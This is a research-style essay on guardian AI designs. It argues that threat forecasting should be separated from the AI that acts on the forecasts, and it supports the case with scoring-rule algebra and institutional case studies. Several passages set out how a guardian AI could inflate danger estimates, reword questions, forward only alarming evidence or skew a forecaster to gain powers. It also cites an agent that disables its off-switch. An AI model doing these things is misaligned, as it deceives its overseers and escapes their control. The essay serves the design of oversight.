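# Separating threat forecasting from action in guardian AI designs

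## Why a guardian AI should not estimate the danger that sets its own powers

In AI safety research, a guardian AI is a hypothetical AI with great power and limited authority whose task is to prevent catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or the release of an AI that nobody can control. It needs more freedom to act when the danger is greater. If it also estimates the danger, it sets its own powers and can gain more of them by giving a higher estimate.

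The remedy is to have a separate forecaster estimate the danger. The forecaster can be a person, group, market or another AI, as long as it takes no protective action itself. Because there is no guardian AI to observe, the evidence for this split comes from theory, small experiments, current models and human institutions, and the main argument is a short piece of algebra.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

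The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an early and fairly detailed design, which he called the AI Nanny. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) starts from the worry that AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology let people do ever more damage with less money and education, while regulators move too slowly to keep up. A vastly superhuman AI that reliably respected human values might solve the problem permanently, but nobody knew how to make one. The Nanny would delay the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence advances too fast for people to follow or steer, until humanity had worked out how to bring about a good one. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) also allows for a version that would hold it off forever.

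In Goertzel's sketch, the Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge force of robots. Goertzel also set limits on these powers. The Nanny would be strongly inhibited from changing its own goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would have to stay open to the suggestion that it was misreading its goals. Within 200 years (a number Goertzel admits is arbitrary), it would hand control to a more intelligent AI.

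Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon doubted that this was the easier project. According to a summary on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI and rationality, they argued that building a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building an AI with fully human-friendly goals. Goertzel disagreed but acknowledged that the risk was not small, answering only "Oops" to the question of what happens if someone spots a fatal flaw just after launch.

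None of the limits on Goertzel's Nanny covers how it judges danger. Goertzel argues that it would recognise a threatening new technology because it would be far cleverer than the people it watched, like a bright person supervising a room of chimpanzees. This addresses its competence but not its incentives. One of the limits, which concerns what a majority would oppose, even depends on the Nanny's judgement of danger. What people oppose depends on how much danger they think they are in, and the Nanny, with its surveillance network, would be their main source of information about that.

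### Impact penalties and impact budgets

Researchers on low-impact AI have tried to express as a number the kind of limit that Goertzel wrote in words. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave an AI the objective U = u − μR, where u is its ordinary goal, R measures how far the world differs from one in which the AI was never switched on, and μ sets how heavily that difference counts. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. In small grid-world puzzles, agents with this penalty could reach their targets without side effects such as wedging a crate in a corner, even when the researchers chose the other goals at random. However, the simplest version disabled its off-switch, a failure that matters a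 good deal in a guardian. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, applied the approach to language-model agents, using a penalty weight that rises after losses and falls while things go well. It remains doubtful whether these methods will work in the open world, where, as *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out, an agent cannot fully observe the states that the measures compare.

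A designer can also turn the penalty into a cap, called an impact budget, on how much a guardian AI may change the world.

A fixed impact budget suits a guardian badly. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid on course for Earth. If people ask a single low-impact AI to aim the laser that would deflect it, the penalty prevents the AI from helping, because saving the planet is a very large impact. They propose using two AIs, each of which computes one coordinate for the laser while acting as though the other were switched off. That can work when people know beforehand which large change they want, but a guardian exists partly to handle dangers that nobody has listed. A budget big enough for an asteroid would remove most of the safety if it were available every day. The guardian also can't learn the right setting from its losses, as Overman and Bayati's rule does, because the first loss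 may leave no chance to adjust.

So the budget should rise with the danger. The simplest rule multiplies a constant b by the reported probability of catastrophe, r. If b is 100 units of impact, the budget is 2 units when r is 2% and 12 units when r is 12%.

It is hard to define a unit of impact and to decide who should measure it. Naiff and Goel (2023) observed in *Low-impact agency* that an agent judges its impact through its own model of the world, so it gains by distorting that model until its actions look harmless. A guardian that also estimates the danger can distort that estimate too, which would raise the limit on how much impact it may have. Giving the estimate to an outside forecaster removes the second opportunity but not the first.

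### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event as a number, such as a 2% chance of a catastrophic pandemic next year. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it rates at 2% happen about 2% of the time, events it rates at 30% happen about 30% of the time, and so on. Someone who acts on forecasts can make two kinds of mistake: a false alarm, when they warn of a catastrophe that doesn't happen, and a miss, when one happens without a warning.

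A single forecast of 2% is hard to call right or wrong, so forecasters' clients use scoring rules, which turn a forecast and an outcome into a score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the standard definition of a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster maximizes its expected score by reporting its true belief. Under a strictly proper rule, any other report has a lower expected score.

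Two strictly proper scoring rules are widely used. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the true probability is 2% and the forecaster reports 2%, the score is 0.02² = 0.0004 after a quiet year and 0.98² = 0.9604 after a catastrophe. Weighting these by 98% and 2% gives an expected score of 0.0196. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher scores (closer to zero) are better. The table compares the honest report with an inflated one.

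| Rule and report | Quiet year (98%) | Catastrophe (2%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, reports 2% | 0.0004 | 0.9604 | 0.0196 |
| Brier, reports 12% | 0.0144 | 0.7744 | 0.0296 |
| Logarithmic, reports 2% | −0.020 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| Logarithmic, reports 12% | −0.128 | −2.120 | −0.168 |

Honest reporting gets the better expected score under both the Brier and logarithmic rules. The Brier gap is 0.01, which is (0.12 − 0.02)². In general, if the true probability is p, reporting r instead worsens the expected Brier score by (r − p)². The two rules treat rare events very differently. Rounding 2% down to zero worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0004, but the logarithmic penalty is infinite if a catastrophe rated impossible happens.

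All this assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score and that the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows that strictly proper scoring rules can stop rewarding honest forecasts when a forecast changes the outcome.

Boutilier gives an example of a forecaster with an outside interest. A small-town mayor must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall, and asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and would get a small kickback if the mayor books it, so the forecaster has a reason to predict rain.

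### How the budget inflates the forecast

A guardian that sets its own budget is in the position of that weather forecaster. Suppose it values each unit of impact budget at v, receives b·r units when it reports r, and pays a penalty of k(r − p)² for inaccuracy. Nobody can observe p, so nobody can charge this penalty directly, but k times the Brier score produces the same charge on average. The guardian's expected payoff, leaving out a constant, is

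W(r) = v·b·r − k(r − p)².

Raising the report slightly brings in vb and costs 2k(r − p). At first the extra cost is nil, because the penalty is flat around the honest answer. The guardian does best to keep going until the two are equal, at

r = p + vb/(2k).

If p = 2%, b = 100, v = 1 and k = 500, then vb/(2k) is 100/1,000, or ten percentage points, so the guardian's best report is 12%. An honest report of 2% would earn 2. Reporting 12% earns 12 from the budget and loses 5 for inaccuracy, leaving 7. Any report between 2% and 22% earns more than the honest one. If v = 0, the guardian's best report is 2%.

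The amount by which the guardian overstates a threat does not depend on the threat's true probability, p. Adding ten percentage points to a true 40% raises the estimate by a quarter, but adding them to 2% makes the estimate six times the true value, and adding them to 0.1% makes it about a hundred times. Catastrophes tend to have low probabilities, where the relative error is largest.

Harsher penalties reduce the bias but don't eliminate it. With k at 5,000, the guardian reports 3% when the true figure is 2%. Cutting v to 0.1 while keeping k at its original value also gives 3%. The bias is proportional to any remaining stake and to b, the scale of the budget.

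If people knew v, they could subtract the ten points of bias and recover the true 2%. Boutilier proves something similar for experts with an interest in the decision. A decision maker who knows exactly what the expert stands to gain can design payments that restore honesty, while one who does not know can in general only put bounds on the misreporting. An AI's v is not written down anywhere, so people would have to estimate it. If they put it at 0.5 and it is really 1, five points of inflation remain after the correction. Subtraction also fails near the top of the scale, because no report can exceed 100%. With ten points of inflation, the AI reports every true probability above 90% as 100%, and people cannot tell those cases apart. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* finds both features in a more general economic model. Senders who face a penalty for lying nearly always exaggerate,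 by an amount that depends on the penalty, and some senders with different information send the same highest messages.

Even a well-designed guardian can have v > 0. A system whose job is to prevent catastrophes can do it better with more room to act, so it has a use for every extra unit of budget. Goertzel's Nanny would have more uses still, because it would also work to abolish disease and scarcity. Goertzel argues that "power corrupts" describes human psychology and is not a law of intelligent systems, but v can be positive without corruption. v would be zero if the guardian weighed the harm of its own interventions exactly as people do. Such a guardian would hardly need a budget, though, and building one faces Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection.

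Even innocent preferences can have the same effect. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) analyzes a forecaster who cares more about scores that arrive sooner. When a question can resolve "yes" early but can resolve "no" only at the deadline, as with "Will there be a catastrophe by 2035?", this forecaster does best by reporting too high a probability.

### Inflation without deceit

Threat inflation means reporting a danger as more likely or worse than the evidence supports. Writers on foreign policy often reserve the term for deliberate exaggeration. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper distinguishes honest misperception from trying to persuade others by presenting a threat as greater than the speaker perceives it to be. Jane Cramer and A. Trevor Thrall, in a definition that appears in the Cato Institute's *High Anxiety*, also refer to an attempt to create concern, which they measure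 against disinterested analysis. For a guardian AI, that standard matters more than the motive, because the formula that sets its powers does not take intentions into account.

Training could lead a guardian to overestimate danger even if it has no plan to deceive. Suppose developers run a guardian through thousands of simulated years and reward it when no catastrophe happens. Variants that happen to estimate a little high receive bigger budgets, stop more catastrophes and earn more reward, so training strengthens whatever made them estimate high. The finished system may report 12% with no internal record of a more accurate 2% estimate, and a search for signs of lying would find none. This argument rests on how optimisation works in general. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports it by proving that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a stand-in for what people want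 will bring about catastrophe unless the stand-in is astronomically detailed, but the proof does not deal with danger estimates specifically.

Some direct evidence suggests that power itself makes people feel more threatened. In survey experiments in China and the United States, Pomeroy (2025), in *The Damocles Delusion*, found that respondents in charge of an imaginary powerful country saw a weapons-proliferating neighbour as more threatening than respondents in charge of a weak one. A 2020 survey of Russian elites and a large body of American Cold War documents showed the same pattern, though an earlier experiment by Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero suggested the opposite. Pomeroy's explanation is that feeling powerful makes people rely on gut instinct, which may have no counterpart in a machine, so the study is better evidence about the humans who might run a guardian AI than about the AI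 itself.

Because missing a threat may be irreversible, there is a fair argument for making a guardian err on the side of alarm through a low threshold or a generous b, both of which people can set openly and debate. Padding the forecast is a worse way to be cautious, because someone who reads 12% cannot tell how much of it is evidence and how much is caution, and may add a safety margin on top. False alarms are also harmful when the system that responds to them has a robot army.

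### What the forecaster must be like

Reducing v to zero in the guardian is hard, because the budget is useful for the guardian's job. Having a forecaster that does not hold the budget estimate the danger looks more promising, provided that the forecaster meets three conditions.

The forecaster, whether a human office or an AI, must gain nothing from a high estimate. This rules out indirect rewards as well as payment per alarm. A human threat office gains from high estimates if its funding grows with the threat, and so does a predictor if developers reward it for the guardian's successes.

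The forecaster must also gain nothing from steering events. A forecaster that aims only for accuracy has no reason to prefer a high number, but it can still improve its score by making events match its forecast. In the formula, this changes p itself, so even a perfectly accurate report of 12% is not reassuring if the forecaster helped raise the danger from 2%.

The forecaster must also not share the guardian's errors. Suppose both are copies of one model, and the model mistakes a harmless line of laboratory work for a weapons programme. The forecaster has no stake in the result, but it reports a 12% risk when the true risk is 2%. The guardian checks the figure against its own judgement, finds that they agree, and receives the same twelve units of power it would have gained by exaggerating.

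## Dividing the work between forecaster and guardian

A forecaster with no stake in the impact budget can still overstate a danger if the guardian AI controls its questions or its evidence. Someone has to choose the questions, supply the evidence, make the estimate, set the trigger (the rule that turns an estimate into permission to act), and pay and replace the forecaster. The table shows one way to divide these powers. The argument for this division relies on reasoning about incentives and on experience with human institutions.

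| Power | Who should hold it | What the guardian may do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the questions | A board of people who run neither the guardian nor the forecaster | Propose questions |
| Supplying the evidence | The guardian and other sources, with inspectors checking a random sample | Hand over all its raw records |
| Making the estimate | The forecaster alone | Comment after the forecaster has reported |
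| Setting the trigger | Politically accountable people, before they see the estimate | Describe what it could do with a given budget |
| Paying and replacing the forecaster | A body whose own funding does not depend on the estimate | Nothing |

### Inflating a threat through an honest forecaster

Suppose the guardian's only role in forecasting is to choose the questions, and its budget is again 100 units of impact times the reported probability. People are worried that an engineered pandemic will kill a million people next year. An honest forecaster would put the chance at 2%, which would give the guardian 2 units. The guardian instead asks for the chance that any laboratory will break a safety rule while handling a dangerous pathogen. The honest answer might be 90%, which would give it 90 units. The forecaster has told the truth and will probably earn an excellent score. A subtler guardian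 could ask about the same pandemic under ten different descriptions and collect 2 units for each.

Suppose the board chooses the question but the guardian still supplies the evidence. The guardian's surveillance network picks up six independent clues about a suspected weapons laboratory. Three are suspicious, each twice as likely if the laboratory is making weapons as if it isn't. The other three are reassuring, each half as likely. The forecaster starts at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. Each suspicious clue doubles the odds and each reassuring one halves them, so all six leave the estimate at 2%. If the guardian forwards only the three suspicious clues, the odds rise to 8 to 49, or 14%, even though every clue is genuine and the forecaster's arithmetic is correct.

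A forecaster that received only three clues, but had a count of all six, could guess what the missing three were like. The count has to come from a source other than the guardian. For example, the sensors could write to a log that the forecaster can read but the guardian cannot edit. The guardian could still point its cameras at the most alarming places, so the forecaster should also be able to request its own observations.

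Shutting the guardian out of both jobs would be a mistake, because it may be the first to notice a danger that nobody has listed and will often have the best sensors. The board can let the guardian propose questions while keeping control of the wording. It can also ask the forecaster a fixed set of questions every month, whatever the guardian proposes. But a board of people would be too slow to write questions about dangers that unfold within hours, so it would have to write those in advance, with blanks for the place and the pathogen.

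The forecaster shouldn't choose the questions either. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on judging US intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers point out that managers could raise their accuracy scores by taking on more easy predictions.

Tetlock and Mellers also give a good reason not to let the forecaster decide when to act. They imagine several analysts who are equally good at telling which countries are building nuclear weapons, but who need different amounts of evidence before they raise the alarm. Given the same evidence, an analyst who will accept many false alarms to avoid one miss names far more countries than a cautious colleague. Anyone who has to answer yes or no is therefore setting a threshold, even if they don't mean to. A forecaster who reports a probability leaves the threshold to other people. They should set it before they see the probability,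 since otherwise they can move it to get the answer they want.

A forecaster can be more or less independent, depending on how it is paid and replaced. Tetlock and Mellers describe two extremes. Analysts whom politicians can dismiss at will may be afraid to tell them anything unwelcome, while analysts as secure as tenured professors might end up writing only for each other. A guardian's forecaster should probably be near the independent end, with a long fixed term and a fee that doesn't vary with its estimates. It is less likely than tenured analysts to produce work that only other forecasters read, because the question board decides what it works on.

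### Writing a question that people can settle

"How likely is an engineered pandemic?" is too vague to answer or to score. A usable version might be:

*Between 1 January and 31 December 2030, will a deliberately engineered pathogen kill at least one million people worldwide, in the judgement of a named panel of five epidemiologists reporting by 30 June 2031, if the guardian does nothing except monitor?*

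The event is narrow on purpose. "Deliberately engineered" excludes natural influenza and the accidental escape of a natural virus, and a board that cares about those should write separate questions. If the event included them, a forecaster could give a high probability because of influenza, and the guardian could use the resulting budget to raid laboratories.

Whether a forecast proves right can depend on its deadline. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of a Soviet expert who thought in 1988 that the Soviet Union would break up within ten years but not within five. It broke up in 1991, so the expert was right about the ten-year deadline and wrong about the five-year one, though far closer than most colleagues on both. Without a written deadline, any forecaster can claim to have been right but early. The probability also depends on the length of the period. A steady danger of 2% a year adds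 up to about 18% over a decade, so a guardian that could change the period from "next year" to "the next ten years" would raise its budget from 2 units to 18 with no change in the danger.

Forecasts also need to quantify severity, so the board can ask about several thresholds at once, such as at least ten thousand, one million and one hundred million deaths. The probability of reaching a threshold can't rise as the threshold does, so the board can easily check whether the forecaster's answers are consistent. Separate probabilities also stop people from treating a 6% chance of a serious outbreak as a 6% chance of the end of civilisation.

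The panel must then decide what happened, using evidence from sources other than the guardian, such as hospitals and independent laboratories. If the guardian's own reports determined the answer, it could classify a natural outbreak as an engineered one and confirm its own warnings. The panel also needs a rule for cases where it cannot tell whether the pathogen was engineered. Tetlock and Mellers warn that generous scorers can reclassify errors as "almost right", and this is much harder under a rule that everyone read beforehand.

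### What the guardian is assumed to do

The last clause of the sample question, about what the guardian does, is the easiest to leave out. Take a possible attack on a power grid. The forecaster thinks the attack has a 12% chance of succeeding if the guardian does nothing, and a 3% chance if it takes action A, which is to disconnect the power stations' control systems from outside networks. It also thinks the guardian is 80% likely to take action A. Asked "How likely is the attack?", it should answer

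0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 12% = 4.8%.

The 4.8% figure combines the danger with a guess about the response. If people allow the guardian to act only when the figure is 10% or more, they will see 4.8% and hold it back, and the danger will then be 12%.

When the board asks "How likely is it if we do nothing?", the forecaster answers 12%, whatever it expects the guardian to do. This is a better measure of the danger, provided the board defines "nothing". It should mean that the guardian only monitors while police, engineers and hospitals do their usual jobs. If the forecaster has to assume that everyone stops work, its estimate will be too high.

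A threat's probability alone doesn't justify action. The forecaster might also give 12% for an asteroid strike that the guardian can't prevent, and a simple budget rule would still give the guardian 12 units. The forecaster must therefore estimate how likely the threat would be if the guardian took action A. For the power grid the answer is 3%, so action A lowers the risk by nine percentage points. If action B would leave the risk at 4% with a tenth of the disruption, most people would prefer B. The board should maintain the list of actions as well as the list of questions, because a guardian that wrote the list of actions could leave B out.

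When asked how likely an attack is if people order action A, the forecaster may assume that they would order it only after receiving alarming news, and so give a high probability. That would make a useful action look useless or even harmful. The board can avoid this by specifying that people order the action today, on the evidence they already have. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because people either take the action or don't, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

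Regulators of toxic chemicals have argued for decades about how closely an estimate of danger should be tied to the available actions. The standard text is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which US officials call the Red Book. It divides the work into risk assessment, the scientific job of estimating a danger, and risk management, the political job of deciding what to do. Assessment has four steps: finding out whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm grows with the dose, how much of the substance people encounter, and what overall risk follows. The Council's committee wanted to protect assessors from improper pressure by policymakers. It also wanted written guidelines for the assumptions assessors make where evidence is lacking. Such guidelines would also be useful for a guardian AI, because whoever picks those assumptions can change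 the estimate a great deal.

The separation was mainly conceptual, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) continued to do both jobs. By the 2000s the main complaint was that assessments didn't help anyone decide. *Panel Calls for Changes to EPA's Risk Assessments* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2008) reports that a new committee proposed a framework for risk-based decisions that starts by identifying the options for managing a danger, before anyone assesses it. The committee wanted to keep the Red Book's overall concept, according to the National Academies summary of its report. Under the new view, as Levy (2009) explains in *An Overview of "Science and Decisions"*, risk assessment is a way to compare options and not an end in itself.

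But when the EPA drafted rules along these lines, the Center for Progressive Reform objected in *EPA's New Framework for Human Health Risk Assessment* that they threatened scientific integrity. Both sides have a point, and a guardian's designers can partly satisfy both. They can give the forecaster a description of what action A would do, but withhold who would pay for it and the fact that an estimate of 10% would permit it while 9% would not. A capable forecaster might infer the threshold anyway, so withholding it only reduces the risk that it skews the estimate. Both sides were also arguing from doctrine, and neither had measured how much separation improves an estimate.

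### Who chose and paid the auditors in Gujarat

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much firmer evidence about the power to choose and pay auditors. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions in three seasons of the year and reported to the regulator. To deter cheating, the court that set up the system required auditors to get a new certificate every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years running, and made a false report grounds for losing their licence. But each plant still chose and paid its auditor. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), less than the cost of taking the measurements.

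Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. They made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors from a central pool at a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the real cost of the work with a little left over. Other plants reported paying about 24,000.
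- They sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These colleges never audited plants of this kind themselves.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at plants under the old rules, where the auditors did not expect it. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% over it. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one that passes without looking too good, and 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

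Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once gave higher readings at the plants that hadn't chosen them, so it is unlikely that the reform worked only by attracting more honest auditors. Some cheating remained under the new rules, with 39% of particle readings falling just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

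Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely among the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely. More honest estimates were useful because the regulator was prepared to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that each part depends on the others. Without repeat checks, auditors could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately, and they could still win work through a reputation for leniency if they weren't assigned at random. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this part helped by itself, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also acknowledge that the people doing the checks might have begun to collude with the auditors if the trial had lasted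 longer than two years.

The plants wanted low numbers and a guardian would want high ones, but the incentive works the same way. The paper also mentions India's national system of environmental impact assessments. A former environment minister described that system's flaw in words that fit a guardian AI fairly well: "The person who is putting up the project will be preparing the report."

The repeat checks are harder to apply to AI. A college could usually measure pollution again within a couple of weeks, but nobody can go back and measure a 2% probability. Inspectors can still check the evidence, for example by visiting a random fifth of the sites where the guardian has reported suspicious activity.

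A flat fee would make no difference to an AI forecaster, either. Its closest equivalent to a client is whoever decides which version stays in service. If a team responsible for the guardian's success chooses among several forecasters, it can favour one that overestimates threats, much as the plants shopped for lenient auditors. Drawing the forecaster at random from an approved pool would copy the first of the Gujarat changes, but it would achieve little if every forecaster in the pool were built on the same underlying model.

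### Deficit forecasts and the 3% line

Finance ministries are more like a guardian than auditors are, because auditors report on the present, while ministries forecast a future that they partly control, and the forecast affects what they may do. Under the Stability and Growth Pact, countries that use the euro agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. Each government makes its own forecast, and if it predicts a breach, it comes under pressure to cut spending or raise taxes.

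Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, compared governments' budget forecasts with what happened. Across 17 European countries, governments overestimated their budget balance by an average of 0.5% of GDP one year ahead and 2.4% three years ahead. The bias was worst where the 3% deficit limit applied. Before the financial crisis, euro governments forecasting two years ahead predicted a deficit above 3% only once, although they exceeded the limit more often than European governments outside the euro. In their one-year forecasts, euro governments already over the limit overestimated their budget balance by 1.7% of GDP more than non-euro governments with deficits above 3%.

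In some countries an independent body also published a budget forecast. Among euro governments over the 3% deficit limit, the bias was smaller by 2.7% of GDP one year ahead where such a body existed, and by 2.8% two years ahead. No EU government was legally required to use the independent forecast, so if these bodies reduced the bias, they did so by putting a rival forecast in public view. Frankel and Schreger caution that the bodies may not be the cause, because a country that values honest forecasts may be both less inclined to bend them and more inclined to set up a watchdog.

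*Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (Frankel and Schreger, 2016) compares official forecasts of the budget balance with those of private forecasters, who had no deficit rule to satisfy. The official forecasts were more optimistic by 0.26% of GDP one year ahead, in a sample of 12 countries, and by 0.48% two years ahead, in a sample of 10. Private forecasters were also willing to predict deficits above 3%. But they, like the governments, did not foresee the huge deficits of the global financial crisis, so having no motive to shade a forecast does not protect against errors that everyone makes.

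Later studies deal better with cause and effect. *Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) estimated the effect of fiscal watchdogs by comparing countries that set them up in different years. In data from 55 European and Latin American countries between 1998 and 2019, governments' growth forecasts became more accurate within two years of a watchdog's arrival, while revenue and spending forecasts took four to five years to improve. The delay fits the idea that watchdogs work by slowly making bad forecasts embarrassing. That mechanism is poorly suited to a guardian AI that might do something irreversible in its first year. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) had earlier found tentative signs that forecasts were more accurate in countries with watchdogs.

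The International Monetary Fund (2024) counted 54 fiscal councils operating at the end of 2024, although its data cover their legal powers and not how far governments respect them. Most of this experience is with a weaker arrangement than a guardian would need. Cameron (2022) explains in *How can independent fiscal institutions make the most of assessing past economic forecasts?* that most countries in the OECD, a club of mainly rich democracies, have an independent institution that scrutinises or endorses the finance ministry's economic forecasts, but the ministry still writes them. Chile goes further and requires its government to use forecasts from a panel of outside experts. The evidence is encouraging, though it comes from only one country. Frankel and Schreger report that Chile's budget forecasts were not too optimistic after it adopted this system in 2000, even during booms.

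### The cost of knowing less

An honest outside forecaster may still be no more accurate than an insider, because the insider knows more. In *Fiscal Forecast Errors*, Merola and Pérez (2012) compared the budget forecasts of 15 European governments from 1999 to 2007 with those of the European Commission and the OECD. The international bodies were no more accurate, and their errors also followed the electoral cycle. Merola and Pérez suggest this is because governments know their own tax and spending plans in advance. Outsiders try to recover that knowledge from the government's forecast, but they can't fully separate it from the forecast's political bias. In a summary with the same title, Merola and Pérez (2014) add that the two bodies were still more independent than the governments, especially in economic upturns.

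A forecaster that can see the guardian's own estimate would have the same problem, and a little algebra shows how large it might be. Let s be the typical distance between the forecaster's own estimate and the one it would make if it knew everything the guardian knows. Let t be the typical size of whatever exaggeration remains in the guardian's estimate after the forecaster has subtracted the amount it expects. If the two are unrelated, the forecaster minimises its average squared error by moving a fraction

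w = s² / (s² + t²)

of the way from its own estimate to the guardian's corrected one. If s is 3 percentage points and t is 4, then w is 9/25, or 36%. The forecaster's typical error is then 2.4 points, compared with 3 if it ignores the guardian and 4 if it copies it. So a forecaster that cares only about accuracy will choose to listen, and will take on 36% of any exaggeration it didn't expect. If the guardian unexpectedly adds ten points, the forecaster's estimate rises by 3.6.

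The solution is to give the forecaster the guardian's evidence without its conclusion. This should be easier for AI than for a finance ministry, where much of the private knowledge is in officials' heads and unrecorded conversations. Engineers can copy a guardian's sensor records in full, and an AI forecaster can read far more of them than a committee could. The guardian could flag records as important, as long as the forecaster can also see the rest and the guardian doesn't include its own numerical estimate of the threat.

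Raw records help a forecaster only if it can understand them. The guardian might recognise a weapons programme in a pattern of chemical purchases that a weaker system could not interpret. If the guardian is as clever as Goertzel's Nanny, most of its private knowledge could be of this kind. The designers would then have to either accept a less informed estimate or build a forecaster about as capable as the guardian, at least at prediction, and keep that forecaster safe as well.

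Accepting the forecaster's ignorance can be dangerous. Exaggeration mostly produces false alarms, but ignorance can also cause a forecaster to miss real threats. It might report a 2% risk when the guardian has seen good evidence for 12%, and people would then withhold the guardian's powers when they were needed. How much this matters depends on the threat. Every observatory can see an asteroid, and it takes years to arrive, so using a separate forecaster loses little information. If a cyberattack develops over a few hours on networks that only the guardian can see, a separate forecaster may lack most of the relevant information.

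## Scoring a forecaster whose warnings change the outcome

When people react to its forecasts, a forecaster trying to score well can do best by overstating the danger. This can happen even if it has good evidence, a well-worded question and no stake in the guardian's budget.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this problem, defines a performative prediction as one that can change reality just by being made. Its examples include a credit-risk model that leads customers to rearrange their finances until the model stops working. Warnings of catastrophe are meant to be performative, since a warning that everyone ignores is useless. But a proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only when the forecast can't affect the event.

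### Why overstating a danger can improve the score

Suppose an attack on a port has a 40% chance of succeeding if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing a forecast of r makes people more careful and lowers the chance to

0.4 − 0.4r.

Suppose publishing a forecast of r lowers the probability of an attack from 40% to 0.4 − 0.4r. A forecast of 10% lowers it to 36%, and a forecast of 50% lowers it to 20%. An honest forecast has to be correct after people have read it, so r must equal 0.4 − 0.4r. The only forecast that meets this condition is about 28.6%.

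The forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is

(0.4 − 0.4r)(1 − r)² + (0.6 + 0.4r)r² = 0.4 − 1.2r + 1.8r².

This is lowest at r = 1.2/3.6, or 33.3%. Once people have read that forecast, the true probability is 26.7%.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, explain the result by splitting the expected Brier score into two parts. The first is the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability p. The second, p(1 − p), measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest when p is 50% and zero when the event is certain or impossible.

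| Report | True probability afterwards | Squared error | Unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.6% | 28.6% | 0 | 0.2041 | 0.2041 |
| 33.3% | 26.7% | 0.0044 | 0.1956 | 0.2000 |
| 40% | 24% | 0.0256 | 0.1824 | 0.2080 |

Raising the forecast from the honest 28.6% to 33.3% adds 0.0044 to the forecaster's penalty for inaccuracy. But it subtracts 0.0085 from the penalty for unpredictability, because frightened people take precautions and make the attack less likely. Any forecast between 28.6% and 38.1% scores better than the honest one. If the guardian's impact budget is 100 units times the forecast, reporting 33.3% raises the budget from 28.6 to 33.3 units, even though the forecaster isn't scored on the budget.

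If the self-consistent forecast were above 50%, the same forecaster would understate the danger, because making the event more likely would then make it more predictable. But most catastrophes are far less likely than that, so a forecaster whose warnings reduce the danger will usually gain by exaggerating.

The effect can be much larger when a forecast triggers an action. Suppose people let the guardian disconnect a power grid's control systems whenever the forecast chance of a successful attack is 10% or more. That chance is 5% if the guardian stays out and 1% if it acts. If people ask the forecaster how likely a successful attack is, it can correctly report 5% and expect a Brier score of 0.0475 (lower is better). Or it can report 10%, which triggers the disconnection, cuts the chance to 1%, and gives an expected score of 0.018. The second forecast scores better even though it is nine percentage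 points too high. The score therefore rewards the forecaster for triggering a disconnection at a 5% risk, which people set the 10% threshold to prevent.

Sometimes any forecast would make itself wrong. Suppose the guardian acts only on forecasts of 10% or more, and an attack has a 12% chance if it doesn't act and a 3% chance if it does. A forecast of 10% or more lowers the chance to 3%, while any lower forecast leaves it at 12%. Boeken and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a forecast of many Covid-19 infections leads to social distancing that prevents them, while a forecast of few leads to no action and many infections.

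### How far the best report can be from the truth

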